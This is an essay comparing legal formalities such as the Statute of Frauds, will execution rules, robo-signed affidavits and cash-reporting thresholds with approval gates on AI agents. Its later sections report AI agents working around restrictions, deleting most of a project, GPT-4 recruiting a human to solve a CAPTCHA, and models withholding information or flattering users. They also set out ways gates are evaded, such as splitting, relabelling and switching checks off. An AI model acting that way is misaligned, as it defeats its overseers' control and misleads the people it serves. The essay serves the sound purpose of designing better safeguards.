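English judges soon began to soften the Statute of Frauds. Under the doctrine of part performance, a court may enforce an oral agreement that the statute covers if one side has already acted on it. Stramignoni's *At the Dawn of Part Performance* (1997) traces the doctrine to *Potts v. Turvin*, which Lord Nottingham heard in 1681, less than four years after the statute took effect.

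Potts had signed over a mortgaged property to Turvin, apparently as security for a loan. In return, Turvin had promised to seal a document that would cancel the transfer once Potts repaid him. Turvin then refused to seal it and argued that the Act protected him because his promise was oral. Nottingham, who had helped draft the Act, rejected this defence. He explained in his own note that part of the agreement "was executed in writing", so he may have thought he was applying the Act rather than making an exception to it.

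*Butcher v. Stapely* (1686) is a clearer example. Richard Butcher agreed to sell land to Thomas Butcher for £700 and let him take possession, but signed nothing. Richard then decided to sell to Stapely, who had offered £740. Lord Jeffreys ordered Richard to honour the first agreement. In a later case, Lord Hardwicke said that any other reading would make the Act "a guard and protection to fraud".

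Possession of land is fairly good evidence of a sale, because owners rarely hand land over without an agreement. The judges were in effect accepting another external sign in place of a signature. But they then had to decide which acts counted. In a 1683 case that Stramignoni discusses, a judge was already distinguishing money spent on necessary repairs and improvements from money the claimant had spent to suit his own taste.

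Kennedy argues that judges who find it hard to apply a strict rule in an extreme case tend to invent an exception or stretch the facts. Each successful evasion makes it seem more unjust to apply the rule rigidly next time, and eventually people can no longer tell what the rule requires. He thinks the result can discourage people from taking care over form even more than an open standard would. If he is right, lawmakers who choose a strict rule may get neither its certainty nor the fairness of a standard.

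### Forgiving defects in wills

Judges were slower to make exceptions for wills. In 1975 Langbein proposed a test called substantial compliance, which would judge a defective will by its intent and purposes, but it had little direct success. Queensland enacted a version, but Langbein found that judges there had read it so narrowly that it was nearly useless. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted his test in 1991 to save a will whose witnesses had signed an attached affidavit instead of the will itself. By 2017 no other American appellate court had expressly adopted it.

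The test is also limited because it depends on how close the document came to the required form. A typed will with no witnesses isn't close, however strong the other evidence of intent.

South Australia took a more direct approach in 1975, when a new law let courts accept a document that lacked the required form if there was no reasonable doubt that the dead person had intended it as a will. Langbein studied the first decisions and in 1987 recommended this approach, now called the harmless error rule, in place of his own, but with a slightly lower standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence. He also noticed that judges readily excused missing witnesses but hesitated over missing signatures, and inferred that a signature does more to prove intent and make people careful than witnesses do.

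The South Australian law also shows how forgiveness of formal defects can expand. In 1994 legislators tried to relax the standard of proof, but they worded the amendment so loosely that a document only had to express the dead person's wishes. In one later case, a woman had filled in a lawyer's instruction sheet and died before seeing the will he drafted from it. The court accepted the sheet as her will. In 2000 legislators restored the requirement that the person intended the document to have legal effect, but judges still accepted some doubtful papers, including one headed "Proposed Will".

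About ten American states had adopted some form of harmless error rule by 2018. California, Colorado, Ohio and Virginia still require the testator's signature, an arrangement Horton calls "partial" harmless error. Colorado and Virginia make an exception for couples who sign each other's wills by mistake, as the Pavlinkos did.

In May 2025 the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed a similar power for English courts in its report *Modernising Wills Law*. Wills would still normally need a signature and two witnesses, but a court could give effect to a record that clearly showed what the dead person intended. A court with this power would probably uphold Groffman's will. The Commission also proposed allowing electronic wills made through a reliable system, and letting courts infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it.

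### Were the courts ever so strict?

Wendel argues in *Wills Act Compliance and the Harmless Error Approach* (2017) that Langbein misdescribed the law he wanted to replace. Langbein wrote that the smallest defect made a will void, but he offered little support for this claim, and his 1987 article illustrated it with only one case, Groffman's.

Wendel compares that case with one that the Oregon Supreme Court decided in 1941. George Demaris was in severe pain and needed immediate surgery, so he asked his doctor to write a will for him. He signed it in front of the doctor and the doctor's wife. The two witnesses then carried it across the waiting room and signed it at a desk in another office. Oregon required witnesses to sign in the testator's presence. Demaris could have seen her sign if he had looked, but not the doctor. The court upheld the will because Demaris had been conscious of what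 they were doing.

Courts in four other states had likewise upheld wills whose witnesses signed only an affidavit, without adopting Langbein's test. Wendel calls this approach "flexible strict compliance", in which courts start from the strict rule but relax a particular requirement when they think it best. He prefers it to the harmless error rule because it takes account of a ruling's effect on later cases. A judge who upholds one carelessly executed will may make other testators careless, or encourage someone with a dishonest claim to try the same argument.

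Wendel's examples show that some judges bent the rules, though not how often, and that the outcome depended on the state. A lawyer could not have told Demaris with confidence that his will was valid, and this kind of certainty is one of the main reasons for having a strict form. Langbein knew about such decisions and dismissed them as "contradictory, unpredictable and sometimes dishonest". Both scholars accept that judges made exceptions, but they disagree about whether a general rule should authorise them.

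A software gate allows only the exceptions written into it. If the courts were often more lenient than their rules, the history of wills may lead us to underestimate the problems a strictly enforced gate would cause.

### Did forgiveness cause more lawsuits?

The main fear about flexibility is that it will encourage lawsuits. A strict rule makes it pointless to ask a court to accept an unwitnessed document, but if judges may forgive the defect, relatives have a reason to submit every note and draft they can find. Emily Sherwin, one of the scholars Horton discusses, argues that even a demanding standard of proof could increase litigation, because people who can't predict the result are less likely to settle. Jane Baron objects that many testators do not know what they want, so judges have no settled intention to find.

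Gerard Caspary, a history professor at Berkeley, may have been one of them. In 2005 he typed a page headed "Last Will", which left most of his estate to the Holocaust Museum in Washington. One line gave his executors "5% (?)". The next day he met a lawyer, who prepared a proper estate plan and contacted him several times to arrange a signing. Caspary never replied, and he died in 2008. He may have regarded the page as his will or as notes for the meeting, or he may have changed his mind. Under the old law the page had no effect, but California's harmless error rule came into force in January 2009, while his estate was still before the court. A relative then asked the court to accept the page. The case went to trial, and the parties later settled and gave the museum a share.

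Horton found Caspary's case in a study that compared 2,453 estates in Alameda County, California, from before and after the change. He had already studied 571 estates of people who died in 2007. He and Reid Kress Weisbord later examined 443 estates in San Francisco for *Probate Litigation* (2022).

| Estates | Design | Lawsuits | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 571 in Alameda County | All estates of people who died in 2007, apart from abandoned cases and wills that only fed a trust | Disputes in 70 estates (12%), including 16 over a will's validity | 851 days on average with a dispute, 475 without; fees of 3.6% of the estate against 2.9% |
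| 2,453 in Alameda County | Court cases from 2008 to 2010, before and after the new rule | Challenges to wills in 33 of 910 estates before and 41 of 1,543 after; the new rule came up five times | No comparison before and after |
| 443 in San Francisco | Each case followed from the drafting of the will to the final distribution, including settlements | Challenges often settled for a high share of the amount claimed | The harmless error rule did not make cases longer or more expensive |

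The rate of challenges in Alameda County fell from 3.6% to about 2.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.4 percentage points to a rise of about 0.5, so a large increase in lawsuits is very unlikely, but a small one is possible. Disputes of every kind also became less common over the same period, so something other than the new rule was probably reducing them.

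The rule added little litigation in the five cases where it was used. Two were uncontested. In one of these, a man had typed and signed an affectionate half-page letter dividing his property among his family, and the court accepted it after reading a two-page brief and three short statements. Two others were already lawsuits before anyone mentioned the rule. The rule caused a will contest only in Caspary's estate.

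This is fairly good evidence about California's rule, but weaker evidence about forgiving defects in general. California's rule covers only defects in witnessing, and the state already accepts handwritten wills, so fewer people need the rule. Horton studied only its first two years, when some lawyers may not have known about it. South Australia had no cases in its first three years, but a total of 32 in 2005 and 2006. If the state still handled about 5,000 estates a year, as it had in the early 1980s, that was roughly one estate in 300. The San Francisco study partly addresses this concern about timing. Opponents of Oregon's rule had feared more lawsuits and fraudulent documents. Multnomah Lawyer's *Oregon’s Harmless Error Doctrine* reports no significant rise in harmless error matters in Multnomah County, though this is a court's impression rather than a count.

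Handwritten wills offer some support for the fear that informality leads to disputes. In Horton's first study, they made up about 10% of wills but 23% of the disputed cases that involved a will. The most common question was whether the writer had meant the paper to be a will. One woman with an estate of more than $5 million wrote a will in her diary and added "Don't read this, please". Two witnesses would have removed the doubt. People who write their own wills may also have more complicated families or less money for lawyers, so informality may not have caused every dispute.

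None of these studies can test the argument that forgiveness makes people careless. In Horton's first sample, half of the testators had signed their wills at least seven years before they died, so most wills that reached court in 2009 and 2010 must date from before the new rule. If the rule made people careless, courts would see the effect only many years later. Carelessness about a gate on an AI agent's actions would show up much sooner, because the same people use the gate every week.

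### How many genuine wills, and how many false ones?

Glover's *Minimizing Probate-Error Risk* describes the rules on making wills as dividing the risk of error between accepting a false will and rejecting a genuine one. The Alameda County records roughly indicate the size of the second risk. In the 873 estates that involved a will after the change, the court accepted two uncontested, unwitnessed documents that the old law would have rejected, or about one per 440 estates. Even if all five documents were genuine, strict enforcement would have defeated fewer than 0.6% of wills.

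Strict form looks better with this figure than it did in the invented example. Replacing the example's 1% with 0.6% lowers the share of illegitimate wills that would justify a formal requirement from about 4% to about 2%. But the true figure is probably higher than the records suggest. Relatives have little reason to file a document they know is invalid, and in a handful of cases people defended a defective will without mentioning the new rule.

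The records provide much less evidence about false wills. The challenges in the larger Alameda County study included 34 claims of undue influence, 11 of fraud and 7 of forgery, but these are only allegations. A forgery that fooled everyone would appear in the file as an ordinary will. Horton also doesn't compare forgery claims before and after the change. His studies therefore show that forgiveness caused little extra litigation, but they don't show that it was safe against false wills.

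One of the five cases involved a suspected forgery. Hassan Ben-Ali hid the death of his son Taruk for about four years and signed Taruk's name on documents. After Hassan died, a will leaving him most of Taruk's property turned up among his papers. It appeared to be signed by Taruk and two witnesses, Taruk's wife and a person nobody could identify. The trial judge heard handwriting experts, decided that Taruk's and his wife's signatures were genuine, and accepted the will. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2013. It held that two genuine signatures could not prove that the third was genuine, and that no reasonable person could find clear and convincing evidence that Taruk had intended the document as his will.

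The case supports both sides. The requirement of a second witness exposed a weakness that the trial judge had missed. But the appeal court also declined to validate the document under the harmless error rule, because it took the standard of proof seriously. Horton remarks that the three documents with no witnesses seem much more likely to be genuine than the two that had one, so partial compliance with a form is not always better evidence than no compliance.

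### Delays and half-finished work

A strict gate on an AI agent usually only delays its work, since the principal can usually supply the missing step later. Suppose an agent starts preparing a company's monthly accounts at 6 p.m. and reaches its first approval request at 6:10, when everyone has gone home. It will have done only ten minutes' work by morning. If the job contains five such requests and each waits half an hour for an answer during the day, the gate adds two and a half hours. The agent could save most of that time by submitting all the requests it can foresee at once, before people leave.

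Stopping a job halfway can be worse than delaying it. An agent moving a shop's orders to a new system might close the old system, only for a gate to hold the command that opens the new one. The shop then can't take orders until the manager is available to approve the command. The judges who developed part performance faced a related problem, because a buyer who had already moved in and paid for repairs would lose more than one who had only shaken hands. A court can work out afterwards what each side has spent, but a gate should prevent the situation by asking for approval before the first step that is hard to reverse. That approval should cover the steps needed to finish safely or return to the starting point.

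### Forgiveness afterwards and overrides in an emergency

Courts can forgive a missing formality because they have time to look for better evidence. The process is slow, but the testator is dead, and the property can usually stay where it is while a judge hears from witnesses and relatives. Oregon requires notice to certain interested people before a court accepts a defective will, which gives anyone who suspects fraud a chance to object. A higher court can also correct a judge's mistake, as happened in the Ben-Ali case.

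An agent's held payment can also wait if the only cost is a late fee. An emergency override, by contrast, lets the action happen before anyone has examined the evidence. The person deciding may have two minutes and only the requester's account. A later review can lead to punishment for misuse or a better rule, but it can't recover money that a thief has already moved.

Urgency alone is therefore a poor reason for an override. Suppose a fraudulent payment loses $10,000 and a late payment incurs a $200 fee. Releasing every payment marked "urgent" is worthwhile only if fewer than about 2% of those requests are fraudulent, and fraudsters can mark their requests urgent too. Now suppose an agent detects a possible intruder copying files and could disconnect the server. A false alarm costs $500 in lost work, while waiting until morning during a real attack costs $50,000. An override is then worthwhile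 even if 98 alarms in 100 are false. The company should decide in advance which actions qualify, and should favour those that limit damage and are easy to undo, such as disconnecting a server or freezing an account.

The Statute of Frauds' rules on oral wills were an early emergency override. They let a dying person make a will without writing it down, since there might not be time, but required steps that were still possible, such as calling three witnesses for a large gift. Such emergencies still occur. In Horton's first study, 23 of 324 testators died within a month of signing their wills, and three died the same day.

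A gate could follow the same pattern. If the finance director is unreachable, two on-call employees could approve the action together from their own devices. The permission would expire within the hour, and someone else would review the override the next day. Frequent overrides for the same harmless purpose would suggest that the normal rule is too strict and needs an exception. Without that exception, staff may start to treat the override as the normal route, much as Kennedy expects exceptions to weaken a strict rule.

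Stopping an agent should require less formality than authorising it. *Boyajian and California's Failure to Extend the Harmless Error Doctrine to Revocations* describes a case in which someone signed a notarised document revoking all their earlier estate plans. The court still upheld a decades-old will, because California's harmless error rule covers making a will but not revoking one. Requiring a signed mandate to stop an agent would be much more dangerous than California's rule. Summer Yue's message "STOP OPENCLAW" should have been enough to pause all further deletions, since a mistaken stop would only have left her inbox full a little longer.

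## How are formal requirements evaded?

Even a requirement that nobody can waive offers protection only if people carry it out properly. They can complete the step without doing the work behind it (empty performance), divide one act into parts that each stay below the threshold for the requirement (splitting), or put the act in a category that has no requirement (relabelling). They can also switch the check off. Deceiving an account holder into approving a payment is a different problem, because the victim completes the step in good faith.

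AI agents also evade requirements. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping, both in evaluations and in internal use.

### Affidavits signed in bulk

In many American states, a lender must go to court before taking a borrower's home. Courts often decide these cases without hearing a witness, relying instead on an affidavit, a written statement in which someone at the mortgage company swears to the debt. The signer is supposed to know the facts personally and to sign in front of a notary.

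Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010, a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned him under oath. Stephan said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day (*Oral Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010). That left at most 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He compared the main figures with the company's computer system and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached, and his staff took the papers to a notary without him.

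Other companies worked in similar ways. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes a Chase employee who had no personal knowledge of what she signed, only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

GMAC apologised for a procedural error but maintained that the affidavits were factually accurate, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. A later review partly supports this defence. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. Signers often had not checked what they swore to, and some documents recorded an oath that nobody had administered. Yet the borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the documents they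 needed to foreclose. Errors in the amounts stated in affidavits were typically less than $500, and nearly half of them hurt the borrower.

The examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Some borrowers had just filed for bankruptcy, some had legal protection as members of the armed forces, and others had qualified for a trial plan to change their loan. A signer who only compares balances can easily miss these facts. The regulators said their sample was too small to estimate how many such cases there were. Signing without a proper check may therefore do no harm in most cases but let through the few that a careful signer would have stopped, and a judge can't tell which affidavits those are.

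The threat of punishment for a false oath did not prevent any of this. Stephan testified in Florida in December 2009 that his staff did not verify the information, and six months later he described the same routine. Later settlements therefore regulated signers' working conditions as well as the truth of what they signed. The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014), which binds one servicer, requires signers to review reliable evidence and sign by hand. The servicer must employ enough people, give them reasonable time, and not pay them by volume in a way that encourages haste. The term sheet does not cap the number of signatures per person. National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* reports that servicers under an earlier national settlement faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for some repeat violations.

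### Medical denials in 1.2 seconds

Many states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and to flag any mismatch. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

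Cigna's internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna also refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a vitamin D deficiency, calling the test medically unnecessary. It rejected his first appeal, but an independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after he had taken it.

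Former executives said that processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Signing in bulk removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Full reviews would have cost more than the denials saved. The review requirement had apparently protected patients through its expense as well as the doctors' judgment. This is a partial exception to the principle that making an action more tedious serves no purpose. But the executive who developed the system argued that individual reviews add administrative costs to medicine, and that some of the denied care was unnecessary or even harmful.

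Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denies nobody care, because the review happens after treatment. In 2025, a judge in a California class action dismissed some claims but let others proceed because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and that a trial is planned for November 2027.

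Cigna's process closely resembles a common design for AI agents, in which a model proposes actions and a person approves them. The legal countermeasures also suit AI agents fairly well, and software can enforce some of them. A gate can block batch approvals, show the supporting documents before it accepts a signature, and limit how many requests one person may approve in an hour. It can also require a specific statement, such as "I compared this account number with the supplier's last invoice". An approver who makes that statement falsely is easier to hold responsible than one who only clicked "Approve". If the approver is another AI model, the company that deployed it has to bear the liability, because a penalty can't take anything from the model.

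The main drawback of these measures is the time they take. At three minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 15,000 hours instead of 100. A company that can't spare the equivalent time to review its agents' requests should require fewer approvals, since otherwise its staff will find their own way to save time. Reviewers can also easily sit through a minimum waiting period without reading the request. The company can test for this by occasionally planting a plainly wrong request, as Anthropic did with its testers.

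### Keeping each part below the threshold

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, a limit that still applied in 2026 according to eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*. A man who has $27,000 in cash and does not want the bank to report it can make three deposits of $9,000, each too small to trigger a report.

The legal response combines a mechanical rule with a judgment about purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits at different branches count together, and weekend deposits count as Monday's. If the man makes all three deposits on Tuesday, the bank has to report them. If he spreads them over three days, the daily total stays below the limit,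 but a separate rule forbids anyone to structure transactions to evade a report. Someone then has to work out why he made three deposits, because a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop takes has done nothing wrong.

The daily total carries over easily to AI agents. Suppose a gate holds payments above $5,000, and a thief persuades the agent to send $4,900 to a new account three times. A gate that adds up the payments to each account will hold the second payment. The rule against evasive purposes carries over less well, because an agent may divide a job without meaning to avoid the gate. It is better for the gate to use the total, regardless of why the payments were divided.

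The company still has to choose how far back to count. For some large cash payments to businesses, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) adds up related payments over 12 months. A gate that counts back that far is harder to evade but interrupts more ordinary work. If a company pays a cleaning firm $1,500 a week, a daily total will never reach $5,000, but a running total will pass it in the fourth week. If the total restarts after each approval, someone will have to approve the cleaning bill about once a month. Counting by account also misses a thief who uses several accounts, as the thieves in the Arup case did. The gate could keep a combined total for all new accounts, but it would then hold more payments in a month when the company takes on several suppliers.

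### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Money is easy to add up, but many of an agent's actions have no common unit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, gives the example of a user who wants to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the detailed invoice rows into a report, then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user allows the agent to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient. Sending the report would break the user's rule only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

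In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. Each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe. Some of these were clearly forbidden on their own, but most were forbidden only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
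| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where approvers let through 7 of 30 with either interface.

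The fall in legitimate approvals matters more in ordinary use than it did in the study, because real requests are mostly harmless. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people approve each kind of request at the same rate as in the study. Among 1,000 requests, the fullest interface would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description, but would also block about 58 more legitimate ones. It would be worthwhile only if an unsafe action did at least 19 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. Approvers would also spend nearly five more hours reading. Assuming the same rates is probably too generous, since people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to become less careful.

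The study also tested a monitor that recorded which files an agent had used to make each new file. With the monitor as a gate, agents carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 test runs instead of 52 for one model, and in 7 instead of 58 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 without its record of file origins.

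This is the equivalent of the bank's daily total for actions that have no amount. But it depends on a complete record. When the monitor had a record of only part of what the agent did and blocked every uncertain action, legitimate tasks succeeded in only 76.7% of runs. Both models were also small (about eight billion parameters each), and a more capable agent may find combinations the tests did not include.

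### Moving an act into another category

The foreclosure review found an example of relabelling. All 14 mortgage servicers relied heavily on outside companies. Servicers had programmes for checking these companies, but the Federal Reserve reports that several exempted the law firms that handled their foreclosures or did not list them as vendors. The checks therefore did not apply to the firms that prepared affidavits and went to court. Some law firms signed documents for servicers without authority, or changed affidavits without telling the servicers.

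The servicers did not necessarily do this to avoid the checks, since some assumed that the investors who owned the loans were supervising the law firms. But a wrong label has the same result whether or not it is deliberate. Regulators responded by ordering servicers to oversee all outside providers, explicitly including lawyers. British Columbia closed a similar gap when it extended its guarantee rule to indemnities. Both changes extended the rules to more of the acts that had the same effect, whatever people called them.

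Arguments about labels will probably be common with AI. In its answer to the California lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". If a law required a doctor's review only for decisions made by an algorithm, patients' protection could depend on who won that argument. A law that applied to any denial on medical grounds would avoid the argument.

AI agents often cause the same problem without anyone relabelling anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 incident reports from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 of them, the agent's software restricted one route to a file but left another open. In 52, a filter judged commands by their wording, which was a poor guide to what they would do. These reports show that a rule about how an agent acts can fail to prevent the harm it was meant to stop, though they can't show how often such rules worked.

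The legal remedy of defining the requirement by effect also works well for AI agents, and for files it can be applied entirely mechanically. The same study presents a file system called YoloFS, in which the user sets a rule for a file or folder that applies to every program that tries to open it. A filter that examines commands would have to recognise every possible way of reading a private file, whereas YoloFS needs only a rule for that file.

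Business decisions are harder to define by their effects. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $5,000 but not for refunds, and a thief asks its agent for a $9,000 refund. The company can extend the rule to all money that leaves its accounts, but the rule will then also cover payroll, taxes and transfers to its own savings account. Each exemption for these creates a new label that someone can misuse. An exemption tied to a fixed list of account numbers is safer than one for anything the agent describes as payroll, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

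### Switching the check off

In 80 of the 290 reports (about 28%), the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The study classes 158 of the reports as confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrated attacks, while the other 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Among the harms and attacks whose outcome was known, 40% involved an unrecoverable loss. But we can't conclude from the figure of 80 that switching off approval makes damage more likely. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with permission checks off, so we would expect roughly the same share of reports if the setting made no difference. The comparison is loose, because the reports cover 13 products and people who switch approvals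 off may give their agents different work.

The law usually responds by making a protection mandatory, as it does with the witnesses to a will. The foreclosure settlement also required quarterly reviews, overseen by an independent monitor, to find any servicer that had fallen below the standards. Both measures can work for agents in a company. An administrator can lock the gate so that neither the employee nor the agent can turn it off, and a separate system can report any period when the gate was not running. These measures work less well for a person who uses an agent on a home computer, because that person is also the administrator.

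A lock causes problems if the check often blocks legitimate work. In 41 of the reports, the problem involved a sandbox, a restricted area where an agent's commands run. Some sandboxes stopped agents from testing or building software, and repeated requests to run a command outside the sandbox led users to disable it. If the company locks such a check, employees may move the work to a tool that the company does not supervise. A narrow exception is often safer. The Cursor user needed permission to delete the duplicates, and that permission could have covered only those files and expired when the job was done.

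Another approach is to give people less reason to switch the check off. YoloFS lets an agent change or delete files without asking, but holds the changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can undo its own mistakes before then. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without the system, and interrupted users less.

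This moves the formal step from before the action to after it, when the user can see what changed. Users may still accept the changes without looking, and undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has disclosed a secret. Leaks made up 17% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack. YoloFS therefore still asks before an agent opens sensitive files. A company would need a similar check before payments and outgoing messages.

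## Where does the comparison between legal formalities and AI gates fail?

Payments and outgoing messages need a check in advance because nobody can take back a secret once a stranger has read it, and stolen money is often gone within hours. Courts seldom face this problem with wills. This is one of five differences that limit how much gate designers can learn from legal formalities.

Few scholars, if any, have applied Fuller's functions directly to AI agents. The closest work, the exchange between Toomey and Hoffman on contracts made by language models, concerns evidence. It supports keeping good records of what a principal authorised, but has little bearing on whether a gate makes the principal think.

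### Undoing an act and preventing it

Declaring an act void works only on acts that people do for their legal effect. Suppose an agent orders 40 laptops without authority and also emails a customer list to the wrong company. A court may be able to hold that the order does not bind the agent's owner, and if the seller has not shipped anything, nobody has lost much. The court can also declare that nobody authorised the email, but the other company has still read the list.

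In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) suggest using nullity against AI agents that break the law for their principals. A person could cancel a bad contract that such an agent induced them to sign, and courts could set aside government directives that came from one. These rules would punish misconduct rather than a failure to follow required formalities, and the article treats them as a supplement. For the gravest uses it favours prevention, because unlawful acts by agents may be hard to detect, their effects may be hard to prove, and the companies responsible may be unable to pay. Governments are even harder to restrain afterwards. The reasons listed in the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* include legal immunity, the practice of paying officials' damages for them, and the prospect of pardons.

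However, legal form also prevents acts from taking effect, usually long before a dispute reaches court. A bank that sees an unwitnessed will does not hand over the dead customer's savings. Treating the will as void is enough here because it needs someone else's cooperation to take effect. Many of an agent's actions, such as a bank transfer or a change to a land register, also need the cooperation of an institution, which can refuse. An email doesn't, so a gate has to stand between the agent and the mail server. Blycha and colleagues similarly want a machine to be able to check an agent's authority "at the time of the act". Their registry would confirm that an identified person answers for the agent without revealing who, and the agent would provide the name.

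Blocking an act is also stricter than making it legally invalid. Under the Statute of Frauds, nobody could sue on an oral contract for land, but the buyer and seller could still carry it out if both kept their word. A gate blocks the act even if everyone involved wants it. The court records leave out this drawback of gates, because people who honoured an invalid agreement had no reason to sue.

### Gates that are not neutral

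Kennedy argues that a formality presupposes a lawmaker who does not mind which lawful arrangement people choose. The law ignores an unsigned promise so that people will express themselves clearly, not to discourage promises. This fits Fuller's theory, which treats people's freedom to arrange their own affairs as "first among equals", according to Kennedy's *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*. But courts also refuse to enforce some agreements because they want to discourage the conduct involved. For example, they may refuse to enforce a contract not to marry, however carefully the parties signed it.

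Many AI gates exist to prevent harm, so their designers are not neutral in this way. Kennedy's discussion of contract terms suggests a test. If the parties can replace a term by clearly stating that they want something else, the law may only be helping them express their wishes. If the court insists on the term anyway, the law has a goal of its own. For an AI gate, we can ask whether a principal who completes the required step gets what she chose, whatever that was.

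| Gate | Does its designer mind what the principal chooses? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director confirms a payment to a new account on a separate phone | No, as long as the director really chose it | Formality |
| The owner types the number of emails before the agent erases them | No | Formality |
| The agent may never empty the trash, but its owner may | No, but the owner has to act herself | Limit on the agent's authority |
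| Two trained people confirm a face match before staff turn someone away | Yes, because a wrong match harms a third person | Part formality, part protection of others |
| Staff need three signatures for any purchase, because the company wants them to buy less | Yes | Deterrent that looks like a formality |
| The agent refuses to write malicious software for anyone | Yes | Prohibition |

Requiring three signatures could also be a genuine precaution against fraud. Kennedy notes the same ambiguity in the law, since every formality imposes some burden and lawmakers do not always say whether they meant that burden to deter people.

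He also describes rules that fall between formalities and prohibitions. On one view of contract law, a seller may break a contract if he pays compensation, and the rule is meant only to ensure that he knows the price and chooses deliberately. A gate that shows a $300 cancellation fee before an agent cancels a hotel booking is similar, because the hotel accepts either decision as long as the customer pays.

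Lawmakers were never neutral about fraud either. Parliament did not care who inherited a farm, but it did care whether someone had forged the will. This supports the comparison for gates that check authority, which include most gates on payments and deletions, but not for cases where the principal's own choice is the danger. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) warns that an agent can serve its user faithfully at other people's expense, such as by setting unfairly discriminatory prices in an online shop it runs. A gate that required the owner's signature would confirm only that the owner wanted those prices.

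A principal's signature therefore should not lift a prohibition. The argument that strict forms cause fewer problems as people learn them also doesn't apply to prohibitions, because it assumes people want their requests to be understood. Someone who wants malicious software would prefer the request to be misunderstood. To stop harm to others, a designer has to ban the action outright or have something judge its content.

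### When the agent completes the form

To make a valid will, Charles Groffman had to acknowledge his signature to his witnesses himself. An AI agent may find the supplier, fill in the order and write the explanation that its principal reads. If it also controls her computer, it may click "Approve" itself, and the approval is then no evidence of what she wanted.

Kolt mentions a test in which researchers used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to recruit a human worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. A website that asked for proof of a human would have received it from a real person, but that person was working for the software. A gate therefore has to identify the principal, not just confirm that a person took part.

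The law addresses a similar problem among human agents. According to Kolt, an agent normally may not pass work to a subagent unless the principal agrees, or an emergency requires action and the agent cannot reach the principal. Some AI agents already create other agents to help them. A gate could apply a stricter version of this rule by barring any agent from approving a request from an agent that created it.

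People usually rely on others to prepare their legal documents. The Pavlinkos' lawyer wrote their wills and was there when they signed the wrong ones. The law accepts this dependence partly because human agents have duties. Kolt summarises American agency law as requiring an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal what she would want to know. Courts would find this duty hard to apply to software, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows". Models can also withhold information strategically or tell users what they want to hear.

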